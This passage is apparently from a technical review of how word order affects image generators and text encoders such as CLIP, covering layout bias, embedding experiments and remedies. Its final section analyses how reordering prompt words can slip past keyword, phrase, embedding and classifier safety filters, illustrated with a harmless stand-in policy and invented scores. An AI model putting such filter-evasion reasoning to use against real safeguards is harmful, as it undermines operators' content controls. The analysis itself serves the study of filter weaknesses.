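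The experiment can't fully separate the effect of word order from that of word choice, because every prompt with "right" also mentions the right-hand object first. The planner might handle "right" badly in any order. A prompt such as "to the right of a cat is a dog" would distinguish the two explanations, since it uses "right" but mentions the left-hand object first.

The step from plan to picture was much more reliable. About 94% of the pictures matched the planned layout, and reversing the order in which the plan listed its objects did not change the pictures' accuracy. This generator's sensitivity to phrasing therefore comes from the planning stage. Rewriting only the box coordinates to match the prompt raised the share of correct pictures from 75.0% to 85.7%.

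Gonuguntla also found that a common way of scoring such pictures can miss the problem. Swapping the two boxes in the plan flipped the layouts, and accuracy as measured by an object detector fell from 75.0% to 47.7%. But an older question-answering model, asked whether one object was to the left of the other, scored the flipped pictures higher than the originals. A newer model, Qwen2.5-VL, detected the swap and agreed with human raters on 84% of pictures. This offers some reassurance about the OTS-Bench judge, a model from the same family.

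### A weaker effect when editing

In the editing half of OTS-Bench, the generator starts from a picture, for instance with a cat on the left and a dog on the right. One group of instructions doesn't specify which animal should change, as in "one animal is sleeping". The score is calculated as before, but from how often the left or right animal gets the action. It ranged from 35.4 for GPT-Image to 83.4 for Qwen-Image, which means that 68% to 92% of valid edits were on the same side. Because the instruction names neither animal, this shows a preference for one side of the picture and doesn't by itself show an effect of word order.

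Another group of prompts gives each animal its own action, such as "dog is sleeping and cat is jumping". The order of mention can match the animals' positions in the picture or reverse them, and the result is wrong if the animals swap actions. The eight generators that could edit pictures got 73.5% to 96.3% of valid cases right with the matching order and 62.2% to 91.9% with the reversed order. The drop was smallest for Nano Banana, at 4.4 percentage points, and largest for GPT-Image, at 14.8.

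These drops are much smaller than the 54 to 80 points for new pictures, probably because the starting picture already determines where each animal stands. But the errors matter more than a swapped layout, because the prompt specifies who does what. Listing the same facts in a different order makes the generator more likely to assign the actions to the wrong animals.

### The same pattern in captions

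A generator can learn to put the first-mentioned object on the left if the captions in its training data usually mention the left-hand object first. *Order Is Not Layout* checked for this pattern in two large public collections of captioned web images. The researchers kept captions that join two objects with "and" or a word such as "near" or "beside", and whose pictures show the objects side by side. The first-mentioned object was on the left in 89.2% of 23,020 pairs from LAION-2B-en-aesthetic and 87.2% of 10,150 pairs from DataComp-Large. People who describe pictures from left to right would produce this pattern.

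In six of the nine generators, the more common layout appeared more often than in the captioned web pictures. If the generators learned the pattern from such data, they also exaggerated it. The comparison is loose, though, because web captions are more varied than the test prompts, and the filter removed every picture with an unclear or vertical layout. The judge from OTS-Bench also labelled the web pictures, and no human checked those labels. A match between data and output doesn't prove that one caused the other. Changing the training data is a better test, and the study did this as one of its remedies.

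### The first steps decide

The bias forms very early in denoising. The researchers reran 500 FLUX-dev samples whose layout had followed the order of mention, starting from the same noise but swapping the two subjects in the prompt partway through. The table shows how often the finished picture followed the new order.

| Step of the swap | Prompt switches from A first to B first | Prompt switches from B first to A first |
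|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 23.0% |
| 2 | 14.8% | 17.8% |
| 3 | 11.1% | 5.5% |
| 4 | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 2.2% | 1.2% |

Even at step 1, only about a quarter of the pictures changed sides, and by step 5 almost none did. This is consistent with the first steps setting the rough layout. The test used only samples that already showed the bias and only one generator, so others may fix the layout somewhat earlier or later.

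### Two ways to reduce the bias

The timing suggests that withholding the order of mention until the layout has formed could reduce its effect without any training. For the prompt "a man and a woman in a park", FLUX-dev starts with "two people in a park" and switches to the full prompt after the first steps. Switching at step 2 lowered the homogenization score from 89.9 to 21.8 for one order of the subjects and from 85.0 to 15.7 for the other. The share of pictures with the more common layout therefore fell from about 95% to 61% for the first order and from about 93% to 58% for the second.

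Switching later worked less well. At step 5, the scores were back up to 39.1 and 41.6. This may be because the neutral prompt settles where two people stand but not which of them is the man, so the order of mention in the full prompt can still influence who goes where. The results for this remedy cover only the balance of layouts, not accuracy on prompts like the clock. The remedy also requires control over the individual denoising steps, which the operator of a generator has but an ordinary user doesn't.

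The other remedy changes the training data. The researchers took 2,000 captioned pictures of two subjects side by side and added a mirror image of each under the same caption, so that "a man and a woman" appeared equally often with the man on the left and with the man on the right. They fine-tuned FLUX-dev and Qwen-Image on these pictures and left the text encoders unchanged.

| Measure | FLUX-dev, before and after | Qwen-Image, before and after |
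|---|---|---|
| Homogenization, new pictures | 88.8 → 47.4 | 91.6 → 50.8 |
| Homogenization, edits | 42.6 → 25.0 | 83.4 → 32.8 |
| Correct, order matches the real layout | 79.8% → 83.2% | 81.8% → 84.7% |
| Correct, order conflicts with it | 24.7% → 49.3% | 28.2% → 57.7% |

Accuracy roughly doubled on the conflicting prompts and rose slightly on the matching ones, even though mirroring could have taught the generators false layouts (a mirrored clock has its 9 on the right). The two accuracy figures for Qwen-Image now add up to 142%, up from 110%. Once word order had less influence, knowledge of the real layout made more of a difference.

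This is the study's best evidence that the bias depends on training data, because a small set of balanced pictures was enough to weaken it. The bias didn't disappear, though. A score of about 50 still means three pictures in four have the same layout, and about half of FLUX-dev's pictures for conflicting prompts were still wrong. In editing, accuracy with the reversed order rose by only 1.3 to 2.7 points.

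Picture quality doesn't seem to have suffered. People rated 400 pictures from each version from 1 to 7, and the average overall rating rose from 4.37 to 4.65 for FLUX-dev and from 4.41 to 4.79 for Qwen-Image. Ratings for realism and freedom from visual flaws fell slightly for FLUX-dev, from 4.93 to 4.86, and rose for Qwen-Image.

Some systems let the user specify positions outside the prompt instead of relying on its wording to convey the layout. *When Do Spatial Plans Help Text-to-Image Generation?* (2026) cites the effect of mention order on placement, and its experiments use an interface that links each object's description to a marked region of the picture.

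### A much smaller effect on appearance

Order seems to matter less for a character's appearance. *Consistent Text-to-Image Generation via Scene De-Contextualization* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2025) studies how to keep that appearance the same from one scene to the next. Its prompts normally describe the character first and the scene second, as in "a photo of a dog" followed by "chasing a frisbee in a park". In a side experiment with Stable Diffusion XL, the prompts put the scene first.

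They removed the backgrounds and measured how much the character differed between scenes, with lower scores meaning a more consistent character. The score was 0.2778 with the character first and 0.2894 with the scene first, an increase of about 4%. The older Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.4118, so the difference between models was more than ten times the difference between word orders. The fit between picture and prompt barely changed, from 0.8865 to 0.8899.

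Tang and colleagues call the effect of order "non-negligible", but they report no margin of error, so it's hard to tell how much of such a small difference is noise. The result is consistent with the strong layout bias, because their scores compare a character's appearance across scenes, and a character who moves from left to right can still look the same. They suggest that words near the start of a prompt get more weight when the generator links text to image, but they didn't test this explanation.

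## How do text encoders and image generators use word order?

Image generators must receive some information about word order, because they repeatedly put the first-mentioned object on the left. Researchers have often described CLIP, the text encoder in early versions of Stable Diffusion, as a bag-of-words encoder, which would give "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse" the same embedding. That description can't be completely right, but it would help explain why "a mouse chasing a cat" so often produces a cat chasing a mouse.

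### Is CLIP a bag of words?

Much of the evidence comes from *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave Like Bags-of-Words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022), which tested CLIP and three other models that match pictures with captions. In each test, the model gets a picture and several captions that use the same words in different orders. Its answer is the caption whose embedding is most similar to the picture's. The last column of the table gives results for a version of CLIP that Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained further on captions with swapped words.

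| Test | Captions to tell apart | Chance | CLIP | CLIP, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Genome Relation | A horse eating grass, grass eating a horse | 50% | 63% | 81% |
| Visual Genome Attribution | A crouched cat and an open door, an open cat and a crouched door | 50% | 62% | 71% |
| COCO Order | A caption and four scrambled versions | 20% | 46% | 86% |
| Flickr30k Order | The same, with captions from another collection | 20% | 59% | 91% |

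A strict bag-of-words encoder would score at chance on all four tests, because it would give every caption in a set the same embedding. CLIP scored above chance, so its embeddings contain some information about word order, but its scores are poor for tasks that people find trivial.

In the order tests, a model could reject most of the wrong captions for their grammar, without using the picture, because they are gibberish such as "scene with remarkable a ball blue a green behind chair". In the relation and attribution tests, both captions are grammatical, and the picture shows which one is right.

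Yuksekgonul and colleagues trace the weakness to CLIP's training, in which the model learns to pick the right caption for each picture out of a large batch. The other captions usually describe something else. If only one caption in the batch mentions a horse and grass, the model can match it to its picture by those words alone, whatever their order. When the researchers scrambled the captions in two standard matching tests, most models lost little accuracy, which supports this explanation.

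For the retraining, they added wrong captions that used the same words as the correct ones. For example, they paired a caption about a horse eating and a zebra drinking with one about a zebra eating and a horse drinking. They also put similar pictures in the same batch. The score on COCO Order rose from 46% to 86%, but attribution improved by only nine points. Some of the gain on the order tests may therefore come from rejecting malformed captions, without much improvement in linking word order to the picture.

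A small experiment supports the explanation based on training. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) trained a miniature CLIP on captions such as "17 is on the left of 19", where the numbers stand for objects and only their order shows which object is where. In one setting, the model reached 98% accuracy on pairs of objects that were new to it. Part of its text encoder had learned to give the most weight to whichever object came first. A model with CLIP's design can therefore learn word order when the training task requires it.

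### The text embedding contains more than the matching score suggests

A low matching score can mean that the information is missing from the text embedding or the image embedding, or that both contain it in forms that don't correspond. The score alone doesn't distinguish these cases. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) examined the two embeddings separately in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but Not Uni-modally*.

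One study tested CLIP's embeddings with a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes weighted sums of the numbers in an embedding. The probe had to predict an object's colour, such as that of the cube in "blue cylinder and red cube", for combinations of colour and object that were absent from its training data. On three collections of synthetic scenes, it was right 99% to 100% of the time with text embeddings and 95% to 99% with image embeddings. But when CLIP had to choose between the right caption for the same kinds of scenes and one with the attributes swapped, it was right only 50% to 58% of the time.

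A weakness of the probe result is that a high score can come from traces of word order that the encoder's training did nothing to encourage. As a check, Koishigarina and colleagues trained new encoders to register which attributes occur but not which object has which, and the probe still scored 85% on their text embeddings.

Their repair of CLIP is better evidence. CLIP scores a match by multiplying the image embedding $f_{\text{image}}$ and the text embedding $f_{\text{text}}$ number by number and adding up the results. They inserted one matrix, $A$, and left everything else unchanged:

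$$\text{score} = f_{\text{image}} \cdot \bigl(A f_{\text{text}}\bigr)$$

They trained the matrix $A$ on correct captions and captions with swapped attributes. On one set of synthetic scenes, accuracy rose from 58% to 95%. Multiplying by a fixed matrix can rearrange the information in a text embedding but can't add any about a particular caption, so the embedding must already have contained the link between colour and object that seemed to be missing. On real photographs, the same method raised the attribution score from 63% to 69% and the relation score from 63% to 82%.

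This matters for image generation because the generator receives only CLIP's text embedding and never compares it with a picture. It may therefore still draw a prompt correctly when CLIP fails to match that prompt to the right image. However, the probes covered only attributes such as colour, not relations such as who is chasing whom.

Text encoders lose some of the information in a caption. In *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) trained a language model to reconstruct a caption from the single embedding that CLIP and similar models produce for the whole text. It recovered the exact wording of 34% of captions in which word order matters less and 15.8% of those in which it matters more. With the larger of two CLIP versions, it recovered 48.4% of captions like "a cat and a dog", 37.2% of those like "a cat chasing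 a dog" and 17.8% of those like "a cat to the left of a dog".

Exact recovery is a much stricter test than picking one of eight colours, since one wrong noun counts as a failure. But an encoder that Kamath and colleagues trained for this task averaged 92.9%, so a single embedding can hold the information. The loss matters less for generators like Stable Diffusion 1.4, which receive a separate embedding for every token.

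### Later words absorb earlier ones

The one-way flow of information in CLIP, from earlier tokens to later ones, is called causal attention. Chen and colleagues write the operation as

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top} + M}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V, \qquad M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } j \le i \\ -\infty & \text{if } j > i \end{cases}$$

The product $QK^{\top}$ contains a relevance score for every pair of tokens, $d$ is a scaling constant, softmax turns the scores into weights, and $V$ contains the information to mix. Adding $-\infty$ to a score makes its weight zero, so token $i$ gets no information from any later token $j$.

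In "a cat and a dog", the embedding of "dog" contains information about "cat", but not the reverse. The embedding of "cat" is the same in "a cat chasing a mouse" and "a cat fleeing a mouse", so anything that identifies the cat as the chaser has to be in the embedding of a later token, such as "chasing", "mouse" or the end-of-prompt marker.

Chen and colleagues tested whether this mixing causes Stable Diffusion 1.4 to favour the first of two animals in a prompt. They replaced the second animal's embedding with one from a prompt that mentions only that animal, such as "a photo of a dog". The share of pictures with only the second animal rose from 20% to 30.25%, while the share with only the first fell slightly, from 46% to 44%. The mixing therefore explains part of the imbalance. But the share with both animals fell from 12.25% to 7%, so the mixed embedding also contained information that helped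 the model draw both animals.

When they blocked all five word tokens and left only the special markers, the generator still usually drew at least one of the animals. The imbalance reversed, with the first animal alone in 33.25% of pictures and the second alone in 42%. The markers evidently contain a summary of the prompt that doesn't favour the first animal. The imbalance also reversed with SynGen, which changes the denoising to keep attention for the two animals in separate parts of the picture. Both animals appeared in 52% of SynGen's pictures, and the second appeared alone more often than the first. The encoder therefore contributes to the bias, but the result also depends on how the generator uses the embeddings.

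When a prompt names two objects with one attribute each, the object named second more often has a missing or wrong attribute, even when both objects appear in the picture. *TIE* (2026) found this in 220 pictures.

*DiT-Air* (2025) compared one-directional and two-directional versions of CLIP. They did about equally well on standard classification and matching tests, but the two-directional version led to pictures that fitted their prompts better. The versions also differed in how they combined tokens into a whole-text embedding during training, so direction may not explain all of the improvement.

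Some newer generators also use text encoders with one-directional attention. T5 attends in both directions, but most large language models, including the Qwen3 encoder in FLUX.2, attend in only one. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) tested such models as text encoders in the Stable Diffusion 2 design, changing only the encoder each time. Larger encoders did not improve every aspect of scenes with several objects.

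*CCG Diffusion* (2026) uses the one-way flow of information from earlier words to later ones. For "a blue banana and a green vase", it precedes the prompt with text that puts the banana on the left and the vase on the right. The encodings of the original prompt's words then include these positions.

The start of a text also influences CLIP's embedding more than later parts do. *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (2025) found this in CLIP and more strongly in Long-CLIP, a version for longer texts. This may be because writers put the important content first. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) tested this explanation by moving the summary sentence of a long caption later. CLIP still gave extra weight to the summary, but also to whatever text now came first.

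### Words beyond the limit

CLIP accepts at most 77 tokens, including a start and an end marker, which leaves 75 for the prompt. If a prompt has 90 tokens of text and the software cuts off the excess, the last 15 never reach the encoder. A prompt that describes a street in detail and ends with "at night, in the rain" may then produce a dry street in daylight. Moving those words to the front keeps them, but the software then cuts 15 other tokens from the end.

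Because CLIP cuts off prompts at its token limit, word order affects which words it receives from a long prompt, regardless of grammar. Two long prompts can contain the same words and describe the same scene, yet lose different words. Vocabulary also matters, because a rare word that splits into four tokens takes up four places. In a generator with several encoders, such as Stable Diffusion 3, another encoder with a higher limit may still process the words that CLIP cuts off.

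### What happens when the embedding loses its context

While the studies of CLIP examined what information the text embedding contains, Spingarn and colleagues tested how much of it the generator needs. They gave Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and FLUX.2 text embeddings that lacked most of their usual information and checked whether the images got worse.

To remove the context from "red" in "a red cube", they collected unrelated sentences that contain "red", ran each through the text encoder, and averaged the embeddings of that word:

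$$\bar{e}(w) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} e_w(s)$$

Here $S$ is the set of sentences and $e_w(s)$ is the embedding of the word $w$ in sentence $s$. The embedding of "red" is affected by "wagon" in one sentence and by "sunset" in another, and the averaging evens out these effects. The researchers built three versions of the embedding, each with a different set of sentences $S$.

For the bag of tokens, a sentence only has to contain the right token, at any position. This loses information about which word the tokens form. "Housework" and "workhouse" both consist of "house" and "work", so they give the generator the same two embeddings. For the bag of words, the tokens must form the same word as in the prompt, which separates "housework" from "workhouse". For the bag of position-tagged words, the word must also be in the same position as in the prompt.

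Only the position-tagged version can distinguish "a white box on a black box" from "a black box on a white box". In the plain bag of words, "white" and "black" have the same embeddings wherever they appear, so both prompts supply the same seven embeddings. The generator's attention sums information from the tokens, so their order doesn't affect the result. In the position-tagged version, the first prompt supplies "white" as the second word and "black" as the sixth, and the other prompt supplies the reverse. These embeddings still don't link "white" to either box, so the generator has to infer from the positions that "white" in the first prompt describes the box in third place, and that the box before "on" is the upper one.

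This works only if a token's position can be predicted from its embedding. Spingarn and colleagues took 230,000 tokens from picture captions and predicted each token's position by finding the position whose average embedding was most similar to the token's. Most predictions were exactly right for all three encoders they tested.

The vision-language model Gemma-3 then compared pairs of pictures, one made from a stripped embedding and one from the full embedding. The table shows how often the stripped version was no worse, meaning that Gemma-3 preferred it or had no clear preference. DrawBench, like GenEval, is a collection of test prompts, and COCO consists of ordinary picture captions. The last column reverses the comparison, showing how often the full embedding was no worse than the position-tagged one.

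| Generator and prompts | Tokens | Words | Position-tagged words | Full embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3, DrawBench | 42.3% | 59.2% | 62.7% | 72.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3, GenEval | 43.9% | 68.7% | 68.6% | 73.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3, COCO | 46.4% | 50.0% | 70.5% | 77.7% |
| FLUX.1, DrawBench | 39.2% | 41.4% | 55.9% | 79.0% |
| FLUX.1, GenEval | 52.9% | 59.0% | 73.7% | 81.7% |
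| FLUX.1, COCO | 55.1% | 56.9% | 64.9% | 82.2% |
| FLUX.2, DrawBench | 31.0% | 40.8% | 54.0% | 85.2% |
| FLUX.2, GenEval | 33.4% | 44.0% | 66.9% | 96.9% |
| FLUX.2, COCO | 43.0% | 56.8% | 66.5% | 91.1% |

The position-tagged version averages about 65%. Spingarn and colleagues conclude that these generators often need only each word's meaning and its place in the prompt, and that the image network infers the rest. A small study with 25 people is consistent with this. On 30 DrawBench prompts, they saw no significant difference between the full and position-tagged embeddings 63% of the time, preferred the full one 20% of the time and the position-tagged one 16%.

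This conclusion needs some qualification because Gemma-3 was instructed to report no difference if both pictures were poor. If a generator shows the wrong animal doing the chasing with both embeddings, the stripped version counts as no worse. The comparison therefore shows how much the generator loses without context, but not how often it gets the roles right.

On GenEval's own scoring, the total for FLUX.2, the newest of the three generators, fell from 82.3 to 71.3, while the totals for the other two changed by about two points or less. Its score on two-object prompts fell from 92.7 to 58.9. Those prompts only require both objects to appear, so the drop has little to do with the meaning of word order.

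Every generator had difficulty with prompts that asked for written text in the picture and with long, detailed prompts. For written text, the position-tagged version was no worse in only 24% to 37% of comparisons, partly because quotation marks change a word's embedding and the averaging removes that change. On a benchmark of long, detailed prompts, it was no worse in 47.2% of comparisons for Stable Diffusion 3, 57.0% for FLUX.1 and 41.5% for FLUX.2. Without the position tags, these rates fell to between 13.8% and 19.4%, so order matters far more in long prompts than in short ones.

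### Older generators depend more on the encoder

On DrawBench, the position-tagged embedding did worse than the full one in 96% of comparisons for Stable Diffusion XL and 99.8% for Stable Diffusion 2.1. The images made from it were unrelated to the prompts, so these generators lost much more than word order.

Both use a U-Net, a network that processes the image at several levels of detail and uses the text embeddings as it does so. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use a diffusion transformer, which cuts the latent into patches and treats them as tokens. In FLUX.1, the patches and the words share the same attention, so the words can exchange information again inside the generator. For the prompt "a photo of a green backpack left to a yellow suitcase", Spingarn and colleagues show that attention to "green" first spreads over the whole picture and then settles on one area, even with the position-tagged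 embedding.

The older generators also have different text encoders, so the design of the image network might not be the cause. To separate the two, Spingarn and colleagues trained a small U-Net and a similarly sized diffusion transformer, both using T5 as the text encoder, on 10,000 tiny pictures with captions such as "a red circle left of a blue square". The position-tagged embedding was no worse in 67.56% of comparisons for the transformer and 26.27% for the U-Net.

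That is good evidence for a difference between the two designs, but weaker evidence that the transformer works out the order. The only relations were "left of" and "right of", so a generator that drew the correct shapes in the correct colours but placed them at random would get half of the pictures right.

### Tracing word order through a small generator

Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) studied how generators of this type work internally in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*. They trained small diffusion transformers with different text encoders on captions such as "red square is above blue circle", using eight possible relations.

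The simplest encoder gave each token a fixed list of random numbers plus a position code, so it contained no knowledge of language. The largest generator trained with it got the relation right 84% of the time. Without the position code, accuracy on the relation fell to 21%, although the pictures still had the right shapes 86% of the time and the right colours 90% of the time.

Wang and colleagues found that, with random embeddings, the generator handled a relation in two stages. First, an attention head (one of many attention operations that run in parallel) linked the relation word to a region of the image. For "above", the head's weights increased towards the top of the image, which marked the place for the first-mentioned object. A second head, most active a few steps later, used this mark to draw the right shape there. Switching off the first head cut relation accuracy from 67% to 33%.

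With T5, the generator instead took the relation from the embedding of the last shape word, "circle" in the example, where T5 had already mixed it in. Hiding that word cut accuracy on relations, shapes and colour pairing by 50%, while hiding the relation word had little effect. Wang and colleagues confirmed this by subtracting the numbers for "lower left" from the embedding and adding those for "lower right". The objects moved accordingly and kept their shapes and colours.

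This shortcut is fragile. The training captions had no "the" before the objects, and the table shows the effect of adding it.

| Prompt | Random embeddings with positions | T5 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| "red square is above blue circle" | 84% | 81% | 76% |
| "red square is above the blue circle" | 86% | 50% | 78% |
| "red square above the blue circle" | 84% | 40% | 77% |
| "the red square is above the blue circle" | 83% | 53% | 79% |

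Adding "the" to the prompt shifted T5's embedding of the last word in roughly the same direction as a change to "lower left" did, and the objects in the images also moved toward the lower left. Inverting the sentence without changing its meaning also sharply reduced relation accuracy but barely affected the shapes and colours.

Spingarn and colleagues cite this study in support of their view that the image network interprets the prompt's language. The version with random embeddings supports that view, but the T5 version relied on the kind of context that they found unnecessary. Both results can be true, because a generator may use context when it's available and still work without it. Training probably matters too. The small generator was trained on only a few sentence patterns, so it could rely on a shortcut that a single "the" would break. That shortcut would keep failing during the training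 of a commercial generator, which uses far more varied captions. In PixArt-Sigma, the one full-size generator that Wang and colleagues examined, most of the spatial information came from the relation word and some from the nouns. However, they traced this on a single prompt, and the generator handled only 8 of 30 pairs of objects with any success.

### Reacting to order without getting the meaning right

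These results explain how a generator can react strongly to word order and still draw the wrong scene. In *Order Is Not Layout*, Stable Diffusion XL, which uses only CLIP encoders, put the first-mentioned object on the same side in about three-quarters of its pictures. Information about word order evidently reaches the generator, but its effect on the picture depends on how the generator has learned to use it.

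In "a mouse chasing a cat", word order identifies the chaser if the generator has learned that the animal named before "chasing" is the one behind. Word order also supports a much simpler rule: draw the first animal on the left. Training favours any rule that helps the network predict the noise in its training pictures. The left-to-right rule helps with most captions that name two objects side by side. The rule about chasers helps mainly with unusual scenes, because the words "cat", "chasing" and "mouse" nearly always indicate the right picture in any order.

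A generator that has learned only the simpler rule will put the mouse on the left and the cat on the right. If both animals run to the left, the cat is chasing the mouse. The word order changed the picture, but the picture shows the opposite of what the prompt describes.

Recent improvements come from different parts of the system. With the full embedding, FLUX.2 scores 62.4 on GenEval's position prompts, compared with FLUX.1's 31.6. It still scores 55.8 with the position-tagged embedding, so most of its lead doesn't depend on context from the encoder. On matching colours to objects, FLUX.2 scores 66.8 with the full embedding, compared with FLUX.1's 54.8, but without context it falls to 49.5 and loses its lead.

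## Why can reordering words change a filter's decision?

Word order affects the images a generator produces, but the results don't always match the prompt's meaning, and filters can have the same weakness. How reordering affects a filter depends on what the filter computes from the prompt. A filter that checks words against a list ignores their order, while one that uses a language model receives the full order but may not use it correctly.

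This comparison of the types uses a harmless stand-in policy that forbids pictures of a cat chasing a mouse but permits pictures of a mouse chasing a cat. The three prompts in the table contain the same eight words. A correct filter blocks the first two, in which the cat is the chaser, and allows the third, in which the mouse is the chaser. The scores are invented, and each filter blocks a prompt that scores above the filter's threshold.

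| Filter | "a cat chasing a mouse in the snow" | "a cat in the snow chasing a mouse" | "a mouse chasing a cat in the snow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decision on the prompt | Block | Block | Allow |
| Word list with "chasing" | Block | Block | Block |
| Phrase list with "cat chasing" | Block | Allow | Allow |
| Averaged word embeddings, threshold 0.50 | 0.71, block | 0.71, block | 0.71, block |
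| Transformer classifier, threshold 0.50 | 0.62, block | 0.47, allow | 0.58, block |
| Embedding comparison, threshold 0.85 | 0.83, allow | 0.81, allow | 0.82, allow |
| Language-model judge, threshold 0.50 | 0.97, block | 0.95, block | 0.04, allow |
| Image filter, threshold 0.50 | 0.93, block | 0.91, block | 0.92, block |

The image filter's row assumes that the generator draws the familiar scene, in which the cat is chasing, for all three prompts. Only the language-model judge gets all three prompts right, but real judges are less reliable than this invented one.

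### Word lists, phrase lists and averages

A word list filter checks each word separately, so it makes the same decision for every order of the same words. It blocks all three prompts if "chasing" is on the list and allows all three if it isn't. Requiring "cat", "chasing" and "mouse" to occur together doesn't help, because all three prompts contain those words.

*T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a safety benchmark for image generators, includes a keyword filter with lists for 14 categories, including logos (440 entries), political figures (202) and weapons and conflicts (20). Keyword lists work well for names, because a brand name refers to the same brand anywhere in a prompt, but much less well for a policy that depends on who does what.

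A phrase-list filter searches for words that stand next to each other, so reordering changes its decision only if it breaks up a listed phrase or creates one. "Cat chasing" occurs in the first prompt but not in the second, where "in the snow" separates the two words, so the filter misses a forbidden request. It correctly allows the third prompt, but only because the phrase doesn't occur there.

The operator could allow a gap of up to three words between "cat" and "chasing". The filter would then block the second prompt, but also "a cat watching a mouse chasing a ball", in which the cat isn't chasing anything. A phrase list can only detect which words are close together, and this doesn't reliably show who is chasing.

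Some simple classifiers give every word a fixed embedding and average these over the prompt. For a prompt with $n$ words $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the average is

$$\bar{v} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v(w_i)$$

A sum is the same in any order, so all three prompts have the same average, and any classifier that receives only this average gives them the same score. *Iterated Integrals as Lexical Fingerprints* (2026), which proposes an order-sensitive alternative, measured an order sensitivity of exactly zero for averaging. Unlike a word list, a filter that uses averaged embeddings can react to "pursuing" when only "chasing" was in its training data, because words with similar meanings have similar embeddings, but swapping who is pursuing whom doesn't change its score.

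### Transformer classifiers

Transformers, the attention-based networks that image generators use as text encoders, receive the position of each token. Many transformer classifiers finish by averaging the token embeddings, a step that ignores position, as *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* (2024) points out. But by then each embedding already reflects the order of the words around it, so any reordering can change the classifier's score.

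The training examples determine whether reordering changes the score in the right direction. Suppose nearly every training prompt with "cat", "chasing" and "mouse" is labeled "forbidden". Those three words are then enough to predict the label, so training does little to teach the classifier who is chasing whom. It may still score different orders slightly differently, for reasons unrelated to the policy. In the invented scores of 0.62, 0.47 and 0.58, for example, the permitted prompt's 0.58 falls between the scores of the two forbidden prompts.

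Pham, Bui and colleagues measured this insensitivity early on, in *Out of Order* (2020), using classifiers based on Google's transformer BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and ALBERT. For each of six tasks, they took examples that a classifier got right, half with each of the two possible labels, and shuffled the words of one sentence in each example. If the classifier needed the word order, its accuracy should have dropped from 100% to about 50%, the level of guessing.

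| Task | Still correct after shuffling all words | Still correct after swapping two nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? | 50.7% | 71.8% |
| Does one text follow from another? | 75.7% | 85.9% |
| Do two questions ask the same thing? | 83.2% | 86.9% |
| Do two sentences mean the same thing? | 83.9% | 96.5% |
| Is the review positive or negative? | 84.0% | 97.8% |
| Does the passage answer the question? | 89.4% | 94.3% |

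Swapping two nouns is closer to the cat and mouse example than shuffling is, and it changed even fewer decisions. For reviews, this is mostly appropriate, because two nouns can usually trade places without making a favourable review unfavourable. It is harder to defend for pairs of questions, because many of the swaps would have changed a question's meaning. Half of those pairs had the label "duplicate", so even if every non-duplicate pair kept its label, at least 74% of the duplicates must have kept theirs after the swap (36.9 of 50 percentage points).

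The grammar task shows that the same networks can use word order when the label depends on it. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022), a reply to this line of research, found that even models trained on scrambled text retain some information about local word order. It also found that some language tasks depend on order far more than the tasks usually tested.

Moderation probably resembles the review task more than the grammar task, because a few words often determine the label. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) found that single words such as "gay", "hindu" and "disabled" contributed heavily when commercial moderation services flagged harmless text as hate speech. A score that depends mainly on one word tends to change little when that word moves, whether the sentence is harmless or harmful.

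### Comparing embeddings

An embedding filter for the stand-in policy would store the embedding of "a cat chasing a mouse" and block any prompt whose embedding is similar enough. The filter works only if both forbidden prompts are more similar to the stored one than the permitted prompt is. In the table, the permitted prompt scores 0.82, between the forbidden prompts' 0.83 and 0.81, so no threshold handles all three correctly. With a threshold of 0.85 the filter allows all three, and with 0.80 it blocks all three.

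Measurements of CLIP suggest that scores this close together are realistic. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) measured the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of a caption and an edited version of it. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The average was 0.943 when the edit flipped the colours in the caption, and 0.992 when it flipped the relation between two objects, even though the caption then described a different scene.

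Some of those relation flips were not pure reorderings, because they must have changed the number of tokens in the caption, which exchanging two words would not do. At CLIP's input layer, the end-of-text marker contains only its own identity and position, so the average similarity there would have been 1 if the marker's position had never changed. It was 0.996. Still, if replacing a relation word barely changes the embedding, exchanging "cat" and "mouse" probably doesn't change it much either.

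*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) tested whether CLIP's embedding of a text is close to the sum of the embeddings of its parts. For 5,000 pairs of words such as "bird" and "swamp", it compared the embedding of "a photo of a bird, swamp" with the sum of the embeddings of "a photo of a bird" and "a photo of a swamp". If an embedding were exactly this sum, the order of the two words would not affect it.

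| Text model | Similarity between the two single-word embeddings | Similarity between the pair's embedding and the sum | Second score if the embedding ignored one word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| CLIP, three versions | 0.61 to 0.70 | 0.87 to 0.91 | 0.90 to 0.92 |
| SigLIP 2, two versions | 0.71 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.93 | 0.92 to 0.94 |
| BERT | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.91 |

Zaazou and Thomas conclude that CLIP and SigLIP 2, a similar model from Google, behave much like Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed embedding. The last column, which is not in their study, makes this less convincing. If two embeddings of length 1 have a similarity of $s$, each of them alone has a similarity to their sum of

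$$\sqrt{\frac{1+s}{2}}$$

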